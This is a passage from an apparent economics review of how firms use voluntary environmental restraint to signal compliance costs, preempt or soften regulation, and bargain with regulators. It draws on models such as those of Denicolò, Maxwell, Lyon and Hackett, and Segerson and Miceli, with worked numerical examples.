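Denicolò assumes that a firm can return to the dirty technology if the government does not respond. Many investments can't be reversed this way. A firm that has rebuilt its plant may have to keep paying the higher costs whether or not a rule follows, and Denicolò concludes in a footnote that this makes signalling less common.

The conclusion is right, but the footnote's reasoning is incomplete. The risk of being stuck matters only if the rule might not come, so it does not change the minimum weights of 0.57 and 1.65, which assume the government is certain to respond. When the signal is noisy and the weight is 2, the risk means the government would have to regulate about 93 percent of the time, rather than 82 percent, for a high-cost firm to break even by copying.

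A bigger obstacle is the government's response. If the efficient firm can switch back, the government has to choose between two clean firms and two dirty ones. If the efficient firm can't switch back, it will stay clean anyway, and the rule would affect only the rival, which finds compliance expensive. In the constructed example, welfare at the low cost is 0.345 if the government leaves the rival alone and 0.325 if it imposes the rule, so it would not impose the rule. The efficient firm can foresee this, so it stays dirty.

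With these costs, signalling cannot work at any level of harm. The government would extend the requirement to the rival only if each dirty unit did harm of more than about 0.27, and in that case it would have regulated without any signal. Signalling can work in Denicolò's own numerical example, where the low cost is zero and the high cost is 1/8, but only if the harm per unit is between 0.219 and 0.245. If the firm can switch back, the range widens to between 0.109 and 0.245.

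In this model, a permanent commitment can remove much of the problem that the rule was supposed to solve, even though such a commitment looks more convincing than a temporary one.

### More firms, and a government with other interests

The model has only one firm that might signal. If an industry has two efficient firms, each would rather let the other pay for the clean technology, because the firm that pays loses some customers to the other, while both benefit from the rule later. Neither may be willing to go first. How firms compete also matters. If they sell an identical product and compete on price, the only clean firm sells nothing in the first period, which Denicolò considers an implausible way to signal.

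The rival does very little in the model, but a real one could publish its own cost estimates, challenge the efficient firm's figures or pay for an independent study. *For Safety or Profit?* (2019) examines a related strategy in which companies obtain stricter standards on their own products by choosing what scientific information to give regulators. The more a government can learn from such sources, the less it has to infer from a firm's conduct, but it must then judge whether the information is sound.

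*Corporate lobbying for environmental protection* (Grey, 2017) drops the even stronger assumption that the government is benevolent, and models one that also values political contributions. In the model, firms that start out identical decide whether to invest in clean production, and the government then sets an emissions tax. A higher tax shifts sales from dirty firms to clean ones and raises the price. In the main version, buyers want the same total amount at any price, so the clean firm gains more from a higher tax than its dirty rival loses. It can therefore outbid the rival, and the tax ends up higher than the harm justifies. If the government values a dollar of contributions at 25 cents of public welfare, the tax is a third too high. Some firms invest only because they expect to be able to lobby for such a tax, and Grey finds that the public is still better off as a result. Similar results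 hold with more than two firms.

Lobbying would work against the efficient firm in the constructed example. Even at the low cost, the rule reduces the two firms' combined profits from 0.222 to 0.178, so the rival would be willing to spend more to stop it than the efficient firm would to promote it. But the government would give up a worthwhile rule only if it valued a dollar of contributions at about 46 cents of public welfare or more. Grey cites an estimate of about 2 cents for the United States, from research on trade protection. If that is roughly right for other policies, Denicolò's result does not require a perfectly honest government.

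Grey also asks why polluting firms so rarely lobby for stricter rules if they can profit from them, and suggests three possible reasons. Firms do much of their lobbying through trade associations, which discourage members from breaking ranks. The firms that would gain may be small or new, with little money and few political contacts. A later government might also repeal the rule. Denicolò's model can represent this last risk as a lower weight on the second period. If the weight falls below the minimum, even a firm with low costs will not signal.

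### Rules that are not all or nothing

The cost of the clean technology matters so much because the government in the model can only require the technology or do nothing. Suppose the government in the example could instead tax each dirty unit by 0.21, the harm it does. The efficient firm would switch to the clean technology whether its cost were low or high. The rival would stay dirty, pay the tax and produce less. Welfare would be 0.342 at the low cost and 0.312 at the high cost, compared with 0.304 without intervention. The government would not need to know the cost, so nobody would need to signal it.

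Governments often set standards anyway, but they can choose how strict to make them. Puller (2006), in *The strategic use of innovation to influence regulatory standards*, modelled a regulator that sees how far firms have improved their technology and then decides how much to demand, with no private information on either side. A firm that invests in cleaner technology makes compliance cheaper, and the regulator responds with a stricter standard. The stricter standard raises the firm's own costs, which discourages investment, but it also raises its rival's costs. In Puller's numerical example, a monopolist invests nothing, while two competing firms invest almost as much as they would if the regulator had fixed the standard in advance. The competing firms stop investing if too much of each firm's technology leaks to the other.

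Denicolò's conditions are easier to meet when the rival is at a greater disadvantage. In Puller's results, the effect changes direction as the disadvantage grows. If the rival's compliance costs are only somewhat higher, the regulator eases the standard to protect competition, and the efficient firm has almost no reason to invest more. If they are much higher, the efficient firm invests heavily, and the regulator sets a standard so strict that the rival leaves the market. If they are higher still, the regulator does not regulate at all. Puller warns that these results depend on the particular numbers and equations, but they show that too large an advantage can hurt the firm that has it.

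When regulators set a standard for each plant separately, a firm with low compliance costs has good reason to hide them, because a stricter standard would burden only that firm. Ambec and Coria (2021), in *The informational value of environmental taxes*, modelled this problem and tested part of the argument on Swedish boilers that emit nitrogen oxides. Local authorities set a limit for each boiler, and the larger boilers also pay a national tax on their emissions. The tax gives owners a reason to go beyond the limit, which shows the authorities how cheaply the owners can cut emissions. Between 1980 and 2012, the authorities revised 60 percent of the limits on taxed boilers and 41 percent of those on untaxed ones, and on average the revisions for taxed boilers were stricter. Taxed boilers were still more likely to face a revision after Ambec and Coria controlled for industry, county and year.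 This fits the idea that regulators learn from overcompliance, although the taxed boilers may have differed in other ways.

Regulators may enforce even an industry-wide rule more strictly against some firms than others. In *Self-regulation and Regulatory Discretion*, Maxwell describes the choice this creates for a firm with low compliance costs. The firm can do as little as everyone else and hope for lenient treatment if a rule passes. Or it can restrain itself substantially, which reduces the risk of a rule more but marks the firm out for strict enforcement if one passes anyway.

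## How voluntary restraint can keep a rule from being made

A firm with nothing to signal can still use restraint to influence policy, because restraint leaves the public with less to demand. The technical director of a trade association for home-appliance makers once argued that "the only way to avoid government regulation is to move faster than the government." Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett quote this remark in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (1998) and build a formal model of the strategy, which the *Journal of Law and Economics* published in 2000.

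Unlike the government in Denicolò's model, which wants to know what a rule would cost, the government in this model has no aims of its own and only responds to pressure from firms and citizens. The outcome therefore depends on how much pressure each side finds worth applying.

### The three stages

In the model, all the firms are identical and no others can enter the market. Maxwell and colleagues note that this rules out raising rivals' costs as a motive, so any restraint must benefit the firms in some other way.

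In the first stage, the firms bind themselves to a level of voluntary restraint, which may be zero. A firm might do this by building the restraint into its plant, selling an environmental group the legal right to decide how the firm logs a forest, or tying its brand so closely to the commitment that it can't back out. If firms could drop the restraint at will, it would have no strategic effect. Denicolò's signal, by contrast, works best when the firm can switch back.

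In the second stage, citizens see what the firms have done and decide whether to lobby. They both buy the product and suffer from the pollution, so they dislike higher prices but still want more restraint than the firms would choose. Before they can lobby, they bear an organizing cost, because they have to find out how the pollution affects them and which remedies would work, and then agree on what to ask for. This is easier for firms, which are few and know what restraint would cost them, so the model sets their organizing cost at zero.

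A new law is possible only if the citizens organize. Both sides then spend money on lobbying, campaign contributions and other forms of influence. Each firm and each citizen keeps spending until another dollar would buy less than a dollar's worth of policy change. Returns diminish because legislators have limited time for any one issue. The resulting law can add to the voluntary restraint but can't reduce it.

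In the third stage, the firms compete as in the Cournot model. Restraint raises their cost per unit and their fixed costs, and each further step costs more than the last.

Citizens will stay out of politics if

value of the voluntary restraint ≥ value of the restraint after a fight − lobbying cost − organizing cost.

The firms look for the least restraint that meets this condition, and adopt it if it costs them less than doing nothing and fighting over the rule.

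### Why citizens accept less than they could win

In a constructed example, each unit of restraint is worth 10 to citizens, and the industry's total cost is the square of the number of units. If the firms do nothing, a political fight yields 6 units, worth 60. The citizens spend 15 on organizing and 5 on lobbying, which leaves them with 40. The industry pays 36 for the restraint and 8 for lobbying, so it loses 44.

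Suppose the industry instead adopts 4 units before anyone organizes. These are worth 40 to the citizens, the same amount they would have kept after a fight, so they have no reason to start one. The industry pays 16 instead of 44.

The citizens accept a third less restraint than they could have won because winning it would have cost them 20. They end up no worse off than if they had fought, and the industry keeps everything the two sides save by not fighting. That saving is 28, because the 4 units of restraint are worth 24 more than they cost, while the benefits of a fight would fall 4 short of the combined cost of restraint, organizing and lobbying.

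### Deterring opponents by making them better off

Economists had already studied how an established firm can keep a competitor out of its market. The firm might build more capacity than it needs, so that a newcomer would expect low prices and poor profits. The newcomer then invests elsewhere, where its earnings do not depend on the established firm. If the established firm's investment made entry more profitable, it would attract the newcomer.

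Maxwell and colleagues treat citizens as potential entrants into politics. Firms usually deter entrants by making entry less rewarding, but voluntary restraint makes citizens better off even if they go on to fight for a law, because a law can only add to what firms already do. The restraint still keeps citizens out of politics because it raises the value of staying out by more than it raises the value of fighting.

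The first version of the example assumes that a fight always yields 6 units, but in the full model, voluntary restraint also changes the fight. Firms that have already made the cheapest cuts would find the next ones more expensive, so they lobby harder against them. Citizens have less to gain from further cuts, so they lobby less. The law therefore requires less additional restraint, but under conditions that Maxwell and colleagues specify, the total of voluntary and required restraint after a fight still goes up.

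Suppose, in the example, that each voluntary unit adds a quarter of a unit to the total after a fight, and that lobbying costs stay the same. An offer of 4 units is then no longer enough, because the citizens could fight for a total of 7 units and keep 50 after their expenses, which is better than accepting 40. The industry has to offer 5.33 units, at a cost of 28.4. This is still much cheaper than losing 44, but the citizens now get 53.3, compared with the 40 they would have kept by fighting if the firms had done nothing.

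### When organizing is expensive, and when it is cheap

In this second version, if organizing costs the citizens f, the industry has to offer (55 − f)/7.5 units to keep them from organizing. The table assumes the firms coordinate their restraint.

| Organizing cost | Citizens' gain if firms do nothing and they fight | Voluntary restraint | Industry's loss | Citizens' actual gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
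| 55 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 40 | 15 | 2 | 4 | 20 |
| 25 | 30 | 4 | 16 | 40 |
| 15 | 40 | 5.33 | 28.4 | 53.3 |
| 10 | 45 | 6 | 36 | 60 |
| 0 | 55 | 0 (fight) | 44 | 55 |

In this model, firms restrain themselves less as organizing becomes more expensive for citizens, and not at all once the cost reaches 55. At that point, citizens would not organize even if the firms did nothing, so the firms have no reason to restrain themselves. Maxwell and colleagues call such citizens "blockaded".

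Firms also adopt no voluntary restraint when the cost of organizing is very low, below about 5, because restraint that fails to prevent a fight only increases what they have to do in the end. If organizing costs nothing, the industry would have to offer 7.33 units of restraint to prevent the fight, at a cost of 53.8, so it prefers to fight, at a loss of 44.

This sudden drop is possible but not inevitable. In the first version of the example, where voluntary restraint had no effect on the fight, the industry could have kept the citizens out even if organizing were free, by offering 5.5 units at a cost of about 30. The cost of lobbying alone would have been enough to deter them. Maxwell and colleagues found that both patterns easily occur in numerical examples. Preemption without organizing costs is more likely when a fight would be expensive for the citizens, either because further restraint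 would be worth a lot to them or because it quickly becomes so costly for the firms that they resist fiercely.

The model's main prediction is that firms restrain themselves more as the threat of regulation grows. Maxwell and colleagues tested this with American data on toxic chemical releases. The drop in restraint at low organizing costs complicates the prediction, because an industry that does nothing may face either no political threat or one so strong that satisfying its opponents would cost more than being regulated.

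The drop also led Maxwell and colleagues to question government support for consumer advocates. American states had begun funding offices, such as a "Division of Ratepayer Advocates", to represent consumers when utilities asked for higher rates. Such support can help a great deal if it lets a blockaded public organize. In the example, reducing the organizing cost from 55 to 25 raises the citizens' gain from 0 to 40. But reducing it from 10 to 0 lowers their gain from 60 to 55, because the industry stops offering restraint and waits for the fight. The industry loses too, and neither loss includes what taxpayers spend on the support.

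### Why firms find it hard to preempt a rule alone

The argument so far assumes that the industry acts as a single firm. When each firm decides for itself, it has a reason to leave the restraint to others, because it pays for its own restraint while all firms benefit from the protection from regulation.

Suppose the industry in the second version has ten identical firms. A unit now measures strictness, and each firm can adopt a given level at a tenth of the industry's cost. With an organizing cost of 15, the firms have to adopt 5.33 units, which costs each of them 2.84. If one firm does nothing, the industry falls short of what the citizens would accept, and they fight for a law. But the other nine have already done so much that the law adds only about 2 units. The firm that held back pays 0.40 for these and 0.80 for lobbying, a total of 1.20, which is less than half the cost of doing its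 share. Every firm can work this out, so the plan fails, the citizens organize, and each firm loses 4.40.

A more modest plan can survive. When organizing costs the citizens 25, the firms need to adopt only 4 units, which costs each firm 1.60. A firm that held back would trigger a fight that added about 3 units, and it would pay 1.70 for the restraint and the lobbying, so it is slightly better off doing its share. In the example, firms acting alone can keep the citizens out only if organizing costs between about 24 and 55, whereas coordinated firms can do so if it costs about 5 or more. Even within the narrower range, firms acting alone may fail. If each expects the other nine to do nothing, it does nothing either, because one firm usually can't satisfy the citizens by itself.

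The example assumes, like the model, that the law requires every firm to add the same amount to what it already does. A law could instead set one standard for everyone, so that laggards would have to catch up. In the ten-firm example, a common standard of 7.33 units would cost the firm that held back about 6.2, including lobbying, so it would rather have joined the others. How easily firms can preempt a rule together may therefore depend on whether they expect it to require equal additions or a common standard.

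In earlier models, which Maxwell and colleagues contrast with their own, established firms trying to keep a newcomer out of a market could have the opposite problem and do too much. Each firm profits from the extra output or quality it uses to discourage entry, whereas in Maxwell and colleagues' model a firm gains nothing from restraint except the chance of preventing a rule.

Having more firms makes free-riding worse, but it doesn't necessarily make preemption less likely. It could also raise or lower the amount of restraint that a fight over the rule would produce. Maxwell and colleagues cite research by Arora and Cason, who found that voluntary restraint was more common in industries with many competitors.

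A trade association can help by requiring all its members to take part, as in Responsible Care. Broad participation may also do more to discourage people from seeking regulation. In *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018) ran experiments on how American voters, environmental activists and government officials responded to voluntary environmental programmes. Relatively modest programmes made all three groups less inclined to seek much stricter regulation, and the effect was strongest when every company in an industry took part.

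### When both sides gain

A political fight in the model usually produces less restraint than would be best for firms and citizens together. Citizens are numerous, so they have a worse free-rider problem than the firms do. Each citizen who lobbies bears the whole cost of doing so and receives only a small part of the benefit. To win any restraint they also have to outspend the firms, and diminishing returns make their last dollars the least effective. (The constructed example departs from this result. The best amount there is 5 units, and a fight yields 6.)

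Voluntary restraint can be even further from the ideal, because if organizing is almost prohibitively expensive for citizens, the industry can satisfy them with almost no restraint. Maxwell and colleagues therefore think it more useful to compare preemption with what would have happened without it.

Firms must gain from voluntary restraint, or they wouldn't do it. It is less obvious that citizens gain, because they might have won a stricter standard by fighting an industry that had done nothing. Maxwell and colleagues argue that voluntary restraint makes fighting more valuable to citizens, because they would end up with more restraint in total and spend less on lobbying for it. If citizens still choose not to fight, accepting the industry's offer must be at least as good for them as fighting would now be, and so better than fighting an industry that had done nothing. In the table, wherever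 the industry offers any restraint, citizens gain more than they would have from fighting an industry that offered none.

The argument holds only if one side's lobbying spending does not have too much influence on how effective the other side's is. Maxwell and colleagues acknowledge that theory gives no reason to expect this influence to be positive rather than negative, and they simply assume that it is small.

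If restraint instead weakened the citizens' position, they could end up worse off even if they judged the offer correctly. Suppose that each voluntary unit reduces the total after a fight by a quarter of a unit, perhaps because legislators decide that the industry has done enough and stop listening to its critics. With an organizing cost of 15, the industry would then need to offer only 3.2 units. The citizens would get 32 whether they accepted or fought, but they would have had 40 if the firms had never restrained themselves.

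The model also treats all citizens as identical. Voluntary restraint can be stricter than a law would have been, as it is in the second version of the example when the cost of organizing is between about 5 and 10. Customers who care about the price but not the pollution would then have preferred the law. The model leaves out people who suffer from the pollution but could never take part in the fight, such as those living in another country. Firms have no reason to offer them anything, so the conclusion that everyone gains covers only the two groups in the model.

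### Should competitors be allowed to agree on restraint?

If preemption benefits both sides and firms acting alone provide too little of it, there is a case for letting them coordinate. Maxwell and colleagues make this case and warn that prosecuting such cooperation as collusion could reduce welfare. As far as they knew, American antitrust law did not forbid competitors from agreeing on voluntary pollution cuts, though it did forbid agreements to raise prices or restrict sales. The Environmental Protection Agency had even held conferences where companies discussed voluntary cuts.

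Coordination looks less attractive when customers care about what each firm does. In *Can collusion promote sustainable consumption and production?*, Schinkel and Spiegel (2017) modelled two firms that first choose how much to invest in making their products more sustainable and then how much to produce. Customers will pay more for a more sustainable product, so each firm's investment takes business from the other. If the firms choose their investments together, they avoid this rivalry and both invest less. With moderately similar products and the lowest investment cost the model allows (γ = 0.5 and r = 1 in its notation), coordination reduces investment by 37 percent. This leaves customers worse off.

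The two models disagree because firms have different reasons to invest in each. In Maxwell and colleagues' model, customers can't tell which firm is cleaner, so a firm gains no business by restraining itself and is tempted to rely on the others. Schinkel and Spiegel also find that coordination increases investment when one firm's investment sufficiently raises demand for the other's product, for example by improving the whole industry's reputation or making campaigners less likely to attack it. For the same moderately similar products, more than a quarter of the benefit must spill over to the competitor. The case for an exemption from antitrust law is therefore stronger for restraint that protects a whole industry than for restraint that helps a firm win customers.

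Competition authorities have been cautious. In 1999 the European Commission allowed makers of washing machines to stop selling inefficient models, partly because customers would save water and electricity. The Dutch authority later objected when energy companies agreed to close five coal plants with about 10 percent of the country's generating capacity. It decided that the environmental benefits would not make up for higher electricity prices. Reducing output in such cases can serve a cartel as well as the environment. Schinkel, Spiegel and Treuren (2022), in *Production Agreements, Sustainability Investments, and Consumer Welfare*, concluded that exemptions could not be relied on to promote sustainability while leaving consumers no worse off. Their model is about products that customers value, though, not about preventing a law.

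### If citizens misjudge what they are getting

Citizens in the model know how much restraint the firms have adopted and know that it will last. If either assumption fails, an industry may be able to prevent a law with much less restraint. In the first version of the example, if citizens believed that the industry had adopted 4 units when it had adopted only 2, they would stay out of politics and get 20, although a fight would have left them with 40. The industry would pay 4 instead of 16. Dana and Nadler, in *Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance*, accept that self-regulation can bring benefits by avoiding the costs of politics, but only if it is genuine and not "greenwashing".

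The experiments by Malhotra and colleagues are hard to interpret on this point because the model predicts that people will accept a modest programme in place of a stricter law, but people who overestimated the programme would do the same. Activists and officials responded in the same direction as voters, which makes it less likely that the effect comes only from an inattentive public. But even people with experience in environmental policy may not know how long a particular company will keep its promise.

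In his Cato Institute article *Green Firms Bearing Gifts*, Lyon argued that voluntary restraint was unlikely to harm the public, because citizens who find an industry's efforts insufficient can still press for a law. They will have saved the money and effort that an earlier campaign would have taken, and they can build on what the industry has already done.

This reply is convincing if citizens notice the problem and can organize as easily later as they could at first, but organizing may become harder. It is easier just after a disaster, when people are paying attention and already agree that something has to change. Suppose the organizing cost is 15 at that moment and rises to 40 a few years later. In the second version of the example, the industry has to offer 5.33 units at first but later needs only 2 to keep the citizens from organizing. Unless the restraint is binding, the industry can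 then drop most of it, and the citizens will find that objecting is no longer worth the organizing cost.

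## Restraint that softens or reshapes a rule

Firms that cannot stop a rule may still be able to influence what it requires. Lyon and Maxwell (2004), in *Influencing future regulations*, point out that the US Congress often orders a new standard but leaves the technical details to an agency, which settles them only after a considerable delay. Firms' actions during this delay can change the standard the agency chooses.

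### Committing before the standard is written

Lutz, Lyon and Maxwell (2000), in *Quality Leadership when Regulatory Standards are Forthcoming*, modelled two firms whose products differ in quality, which can include how clean a product is. In an earlier version, *Strategic Quality Choice with Minimum Quality Standards* (1998), if the regulator moves first and sets a minimum standard, the low-quality firm has to improve its product and the high-quality firm responds by improving its own. The products still become more alike, so the firms compete harder on price and their profits fall, but total welfare rises. If the high-quality firm can instead commit to a quality level before the regulator acts, the regulator sets a weaker standard and welfare falls.

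A constructed example shows how this can happen. Buyers' taste for quality, t, is spread evenly from 0 to 1. A buyer with taste t would pay up to t × s for a product of quality s. Developing the product costs a firm s²/2, and making each unit costs nothing. The regulator chooses the standard that maximizes welfare while keeping both firms in business.

| | No standard | Regulator moves first | Leader commits first |
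|---|---|---|---|
| Leader's quality | 0.253 | 0.264 | 0.243 |
| Rival's quality (equal to the standard, if there is one) | 0.048 | 0.096 | 0.094 |
| Leader's profit | 0.0244 | 0.0159 | 0.0161 |
| Rival's profit | 0.0015 | 0 | 0 |
| Welfare | 0.0692 | 0.0741 | 0.0714 |

The leader, like the low-cost firm in Farzin and Akao's model, would prefer no standard. If a standard is coming anyway, the leader gains by committing early to a slightly lower quality than it would otherwise have chosen. Its product is then closer to its rival's, which makes price competition fiercer and leaves the rival less money to spend on quality. The regulator then has to ease the standard to keep the rival in business.

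The early commitment eliminates more than half of the welfare gain from having a standard. The standard falls only a little, and most of the loss comes from the leader's lower quality. That quality is still more than two and a half times the legal minimum, so the public may well praise the firm for it.

The leader commits to a quality far above its rival's, and the regulator then makes a rule that nearly doubles the rival's quality, from 0.048 to 0.094. The regulator would have made a slightly stricter rule without the leader's commitment, but someone who looked only at the order of events would probably conclude that the commitment prompted the rule. To tell whether voluntary action tightened or softened a standard, one has to compare the standard with the one the regulator would otherwise have chosen, not with whatever was in force before.

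DuPont's pledge to stop making CFCs is open to the same doubt. According to Lyon's article for the Cato Institute, many people credited the pledge with the stricter treaty of 1990. But substantial new evidence that CFCs were destroying ozone had appeared in March 1988, so governments might have tightened the treaty anyway. They set a deadline of 2000, a year later than DuPont's own. These dates are consistent with the pledge either persuading governments to accept a phase-out they would otherwise have rejected or slowing one they would have demanded anyway.

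Softening a rule also affects the public differently from preventing one. According to Lyon and Maxwell (1999), in *Corporate environmental strategies as tools to influence regulation*, preventing a law still benefits society on balance because it saves political costs, but when firms only weaken a standard, their profits rise by less than the environmental loss. Based on their own model, Lutz and colleagues warned against long delays between a law that calls for a standard and the standard itself.

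### Bargaining under the threat of a law

Regulators sometimes negotiate with firms instead of writing a standard. For example, the European Commission secured agreements with European, Japanese and Korean car makers to reduce the carbon dioxide emissions of new cars. Firms have little reason to sign such an agreement unless they expect something worse without one.

*Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection* (Segerson and Miceli, 1997) models a regulator and a firm negotiating how much the firm will cut its pollution. If they fail to agree, a law follows with a fixed probability. With a single firm, there is always an agreement that both sides prefer to leaving the matter to the legislature. The firm generally has to cut more when the law is more likely.

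Suppose that each unit of pollution cut is worth 20 to the public and that cutting q units costs the firm q². The law would require the best amount, 10 units, which would cost the firm 100 and produce a net gain to society of 100. If the law has a 50 percent chance of passing, the firm expects to pay 50 without an agreement, so it would agree to cut up to 7.1 units. The regulator expects a net gain of 50 without an agreement, so it would accept a cut of as little as 2.9 units.

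| Probability of a law | Least the regulator would accept | Most the firm would accept |
|---|---|---|
| 20 percent | 1.1 units | 4.5 units |
| 50 percent | 2.9 units | 7.1 units |
| 80 percent | 5.5 units | 8.9 units |

Bargaining power determines where in this range the firm and the regulator settle. A firm in a strong position can agree to cut about 3 units and avoid an even chance of having to cut 10. A regulator in a strong position can get the firm to cut about 7, more than the 5 units it could expect on average from the legislature.

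Segerson and Miceli also found that an agreement could achieve the best possible result if the law was likely enough, though this was not guaranteed. This could happen, for example, if the agreement lets the firm choose cheaper methods. If cutting 10 units cost 125 under the law but only 100 under an agreement, the firm would agree to cut all 10 once the probability of a law reached 80 percent. A regulator in a weak bargaining position might still get much less.

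The threat of legislation may also depend on lobbying. In *Voluntary Agreements under Endogenous Legislative Threats*, environmental and industry groups compete to influence the legislature, and the resulting agreement still improves welfare and is more efficient than the law would have been.

With several firms, free-riding can make an agreement less likely. *Voluntary Agreements with Industries* (Dawson and Segerson, 2003) gives an example in which two firms each emit 10 units and the regulator wants to reduce the total from 20 to 16. If the firms miss the target, they must pay a tax of $4 per unit. Each firm earns $96 if they share the cuts equally, but $64 if they do nothing and pay the tax. If one firm makes all the cuts, it earns $84 and the other earns $100.

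Sharing the work is not an equilibrium, because each firm would rather let the other do it all. But a firm that expects the other to do nothing is better off making all the cuts than paying the tax, so one firm meets the industry's target alone. The cuts cost $16 instead of the $8 they would cost if shared, because each additional unit is more expensive for the same firm to cut. Both firms still prefer this to the tax.

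If the regulator instead wants to reduce emissions to 12 units, and would set a tax high enough to achieve this, a firm that makes all the cuts alone earns only $36, the same as it would earn under the tax. The firms may therefore also do nothing and accept the tax.

### When early restraint weakens the regulator's bargaining position

In Segerson and Miceli's model, the probability of a law is fixed, but in *Negotiating a Voluntary Agreement when Firms Self-Regulate* (Fleckinger and Glachant, 2010), both the firm and the regulator can influence it. The firm first decides how much to restrain itself, and the regulator then tries to negotiate an agreement. If the talks fail, the regulator proposes a law, which is more likely to pass if the regulator puts more effort into persuading the legislature.

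The firm's early restraint leaves the regulator with less to gain from a law, and so less reason to make that effort. Suppose, in the example above, that giving the law a probability p of passing costs the regulator 100p². The regulator will aim for a probability of 50 percent if the firm has done nothing, but only 21 percent if the firm has already cut 3.55 units.

In the following table, welfare is the net gain to society minus the cost of the regulator's effort.

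| | Regulator can only legislate | Agreement possible, regulator has all the bargaining power | Agreement possible, firm has all the bargaining power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Welfare if the firm cannot act early | 25 | 91 | 25 |
| Early restraint the firm would choose | 3.55 units | 3.55 units | 0 |
| Welfare if the firm can act early | 63 | 80 | 25 |

If the regulator can only legislate, early restraint improves welfare. The public keeps the benefit of the 3.55 units even if the law doesn't pass, and the regulator spends less trying to pass it.

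If the regulator can negotiate and has all the bargaining power, early restraint reduces welfare. The regulator can push the firm to the point where it would be just as well off if the talks failed. A firm that has done nothing would agree to cut 7.1 units, but one that has already cut 3.55 would agree to a total of only 5.5. The order of events is again misleading, because the agreement requires more than the firm volunteered but less than it would have required if the firm had volunteered nothing.

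A firm with all the bargaining power gains nothing from early restraint. It can already negotiate the least the regulator would accept, 1.3 units, and acting early would only raise that minimum. In Fleckinger and Glachant's general result, firms restrain themselves before the talks only if the regulator's bargaining power is above a certain level.

Early restraint is harmless when regulators can only legislate, which is one argument for forbidding them from making such agreements. In the example, a ban would raise welfare from 25 to 63 if the firm has all the bargaining power, but reduce it from 80 to 63 if the regulator has it. The case for a ban also depends on what the regulator can influence. Fleckinger and Glachant found that early restraint makes no difference to welfare if the regulator's effort affects only how strict the law is, not whether it passes.

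Lyon and Maxwell (2012), in *Self-Regulation, Negotiated Agreements and Social Welfare*, viewed agreements more favourably. They found that the option of making one reduces welfare only if the regulator has little bargaining power and the firm can commit to doing nothing if the talks fail. In the example, that threat is not very believable, because after failed talks the firm could reduce its expected cost from 50 to 31 by cutting 3.55 units before the regulator went to the legislature. A regulator that foresaw this would expect welfare of 63 without an agreement and would refuse to settle for less than 3.9 units, so the option of an agreement would do no harm.

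Both papers assume a regulator that wants to maximize welfare, so neither covers one that signs a weak agreement simply to claim a success.

### When the government offers help instead of a rule

Some voluntary programmes involve no threat of regulation. The US programmes that followed the defeat of President Clinton's energy tax offered companies technical advice and good publicity. For *Self-Regulation, Taxation and Public Voluntary Environmental Agreements* (2000), Lyon and Maxwell interviewed current and former officials of the Environmental Protection Agency, none of whom named regulatory threats as an important reason for such programmes. The agency typically used them where it had no legal authority to do more. Johnson & Johnson joined several, mainly for benefits such as free software and a database for comparing the running costs of electric motors. Joining such a programme is therefore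 weak evidence that a company is trying to influence regulation.

Lyon and Maxwell modelled these programmes as small subsidies. In their model, an industry first decides how many of its firms will adopt a clean technology. The regulator can then propose a pollution tax, which is less likely to pass the more it would cost the industry. If no tax is proposed or the tax fails, the regulator can offer a subsidy to firms that adopt the technology.

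In this model, firms never restrain themselves merely to weaken the tax. They either do enough to keep the regulator from proposing it, or do nothing. Lutz and colleagues reach a different result, perhaps partly because the firms in this model are small and sell at a fixed world price, so none can gain by changing how closely it competes with a particular rival.

As in the basic preemption model, restraint that prevents the tax raises welfare. The option of a subsidy can lower welfare, a result that the published version, *Self-regulation, taxation and public voluntary environmental agreements* (2003), also highlights. Suppose expected welfare is 50 if the regulator proposes a tax, 52 under a subsidy programme, and 60 if the industry restrains itself enough to prevent the tax. If the tax is the regulator's only option, the industry may restrain itself, and welfare will be 60. If the regulator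 can also offer the subsidy, it will prefer that to the tax. The industry then faces no threat of a tax and has no reason to restrain itself, so welfare will be only 52.

Firms also have more reason to oppose the tax if they expect a subsidy once it is defeated. Lyon called this the "dark side" of such programmes in his Cato Institute article. A programme can still be worthwhile where a tax has no chance of passing, because the alternative may be to do nothing.

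### Why a firm may hide its low costs

The models so far assume that a rule treats all firms alike, or they include only one firm. In practice, regulators often have some discretion. The Erb Institute, where Lyon is on the faculty, says in *When Does It Pay for Companies to Signal That They Are "Green"?* (2018) that regulators can vary fines, inspections and reporting requirements, grant exemptions, and go easier on companies with high compliance costs.

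Lyon and Maxwell (2014), in *Self-Regulation and Regulatory Flexibility*, examined how this discretion affects a firm that knows its own costs when the regulator does not. The firm first decides how much to restrain itself. If a law follows, the regulator decides how strictly to treat the firm, and can take its earlier restraint as a sign of its costs. The firm therefore faces the dilemma that Maxwell described, between reducing the risk of a law and being treated leniently if one passes.

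A firm with low costs has reason to reveal them through substantial restraint only if

extra cost of the restraint + (probability of a law after substantial restraint × cost of strict treatment) < probability of a law after modest restraint × cost of lenient treatment.

Suppose that a law would cost the firm 60 under strict treatment and 20 under lenient treatment, and that substantial restraint costs 4 more than modest restraint. If the firm does only as much as its competitors, the law has a 60 percent chance of passing and would treat the firm leniently, so the firm's expected cost is 12. Substantial restraint would make the law less likely, but the firm would face strict treatment if it passed. If substantial restraint cut the chance of a law to 30 percent, the expected cost would be 22, including the extra 4, and the firm would do better to match its competitors. If it cut the chance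 to 10 percent, the expected cost would be only 10, and substantial restraint would be the better choice. Because strict treatment costs three times as much as lenient treatment, substantial restraint is worthwhile only if it reduces the chance of a law by more than two thirds.

The firm's competitors would prefer it to reveal its low costs, because preventing the law protects the whole industry, while lenient treatment benefits only the firm that receives it. A low-cost firm that hides its costs therefore leaves its competitors more exposed to a law and the regulator less informed about how cheaply firms could comply.

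In Denicolò's model, an efficient firm reveals its low costs because the resulting rule will burden its rival more. Here, revealing them may expose the firm itself to the strictest treatment. Whether a low-cost firm wants the government to know its costs therefore depends partly on how much freedom regulators will have to treat firms differently.

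## What regulated industries show about the two motives

The models show how each strategy could be profitable, but not how often firms use it. Most of the evidence on preemption comes from American environmental policy around 1990 and from later survey experiments. The evidence on raising rivals' costs comes mainly from research on which companies lobbied for climate legislation and from two well-known cases, Arco's gasoline and DuPont's refrigerants.

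### Toxic chemicals in the American states

Maxwell and colleagues tested their model on 17 toxic chemicals that American factories released between 1987 and 1992. Total releases fell by 40 percent over those years, although the study describes the chemicals as unregulated. If firms were cutting releases to keep citizens from demanding a law, they should have cut more in states where citizens could more easily demand one.

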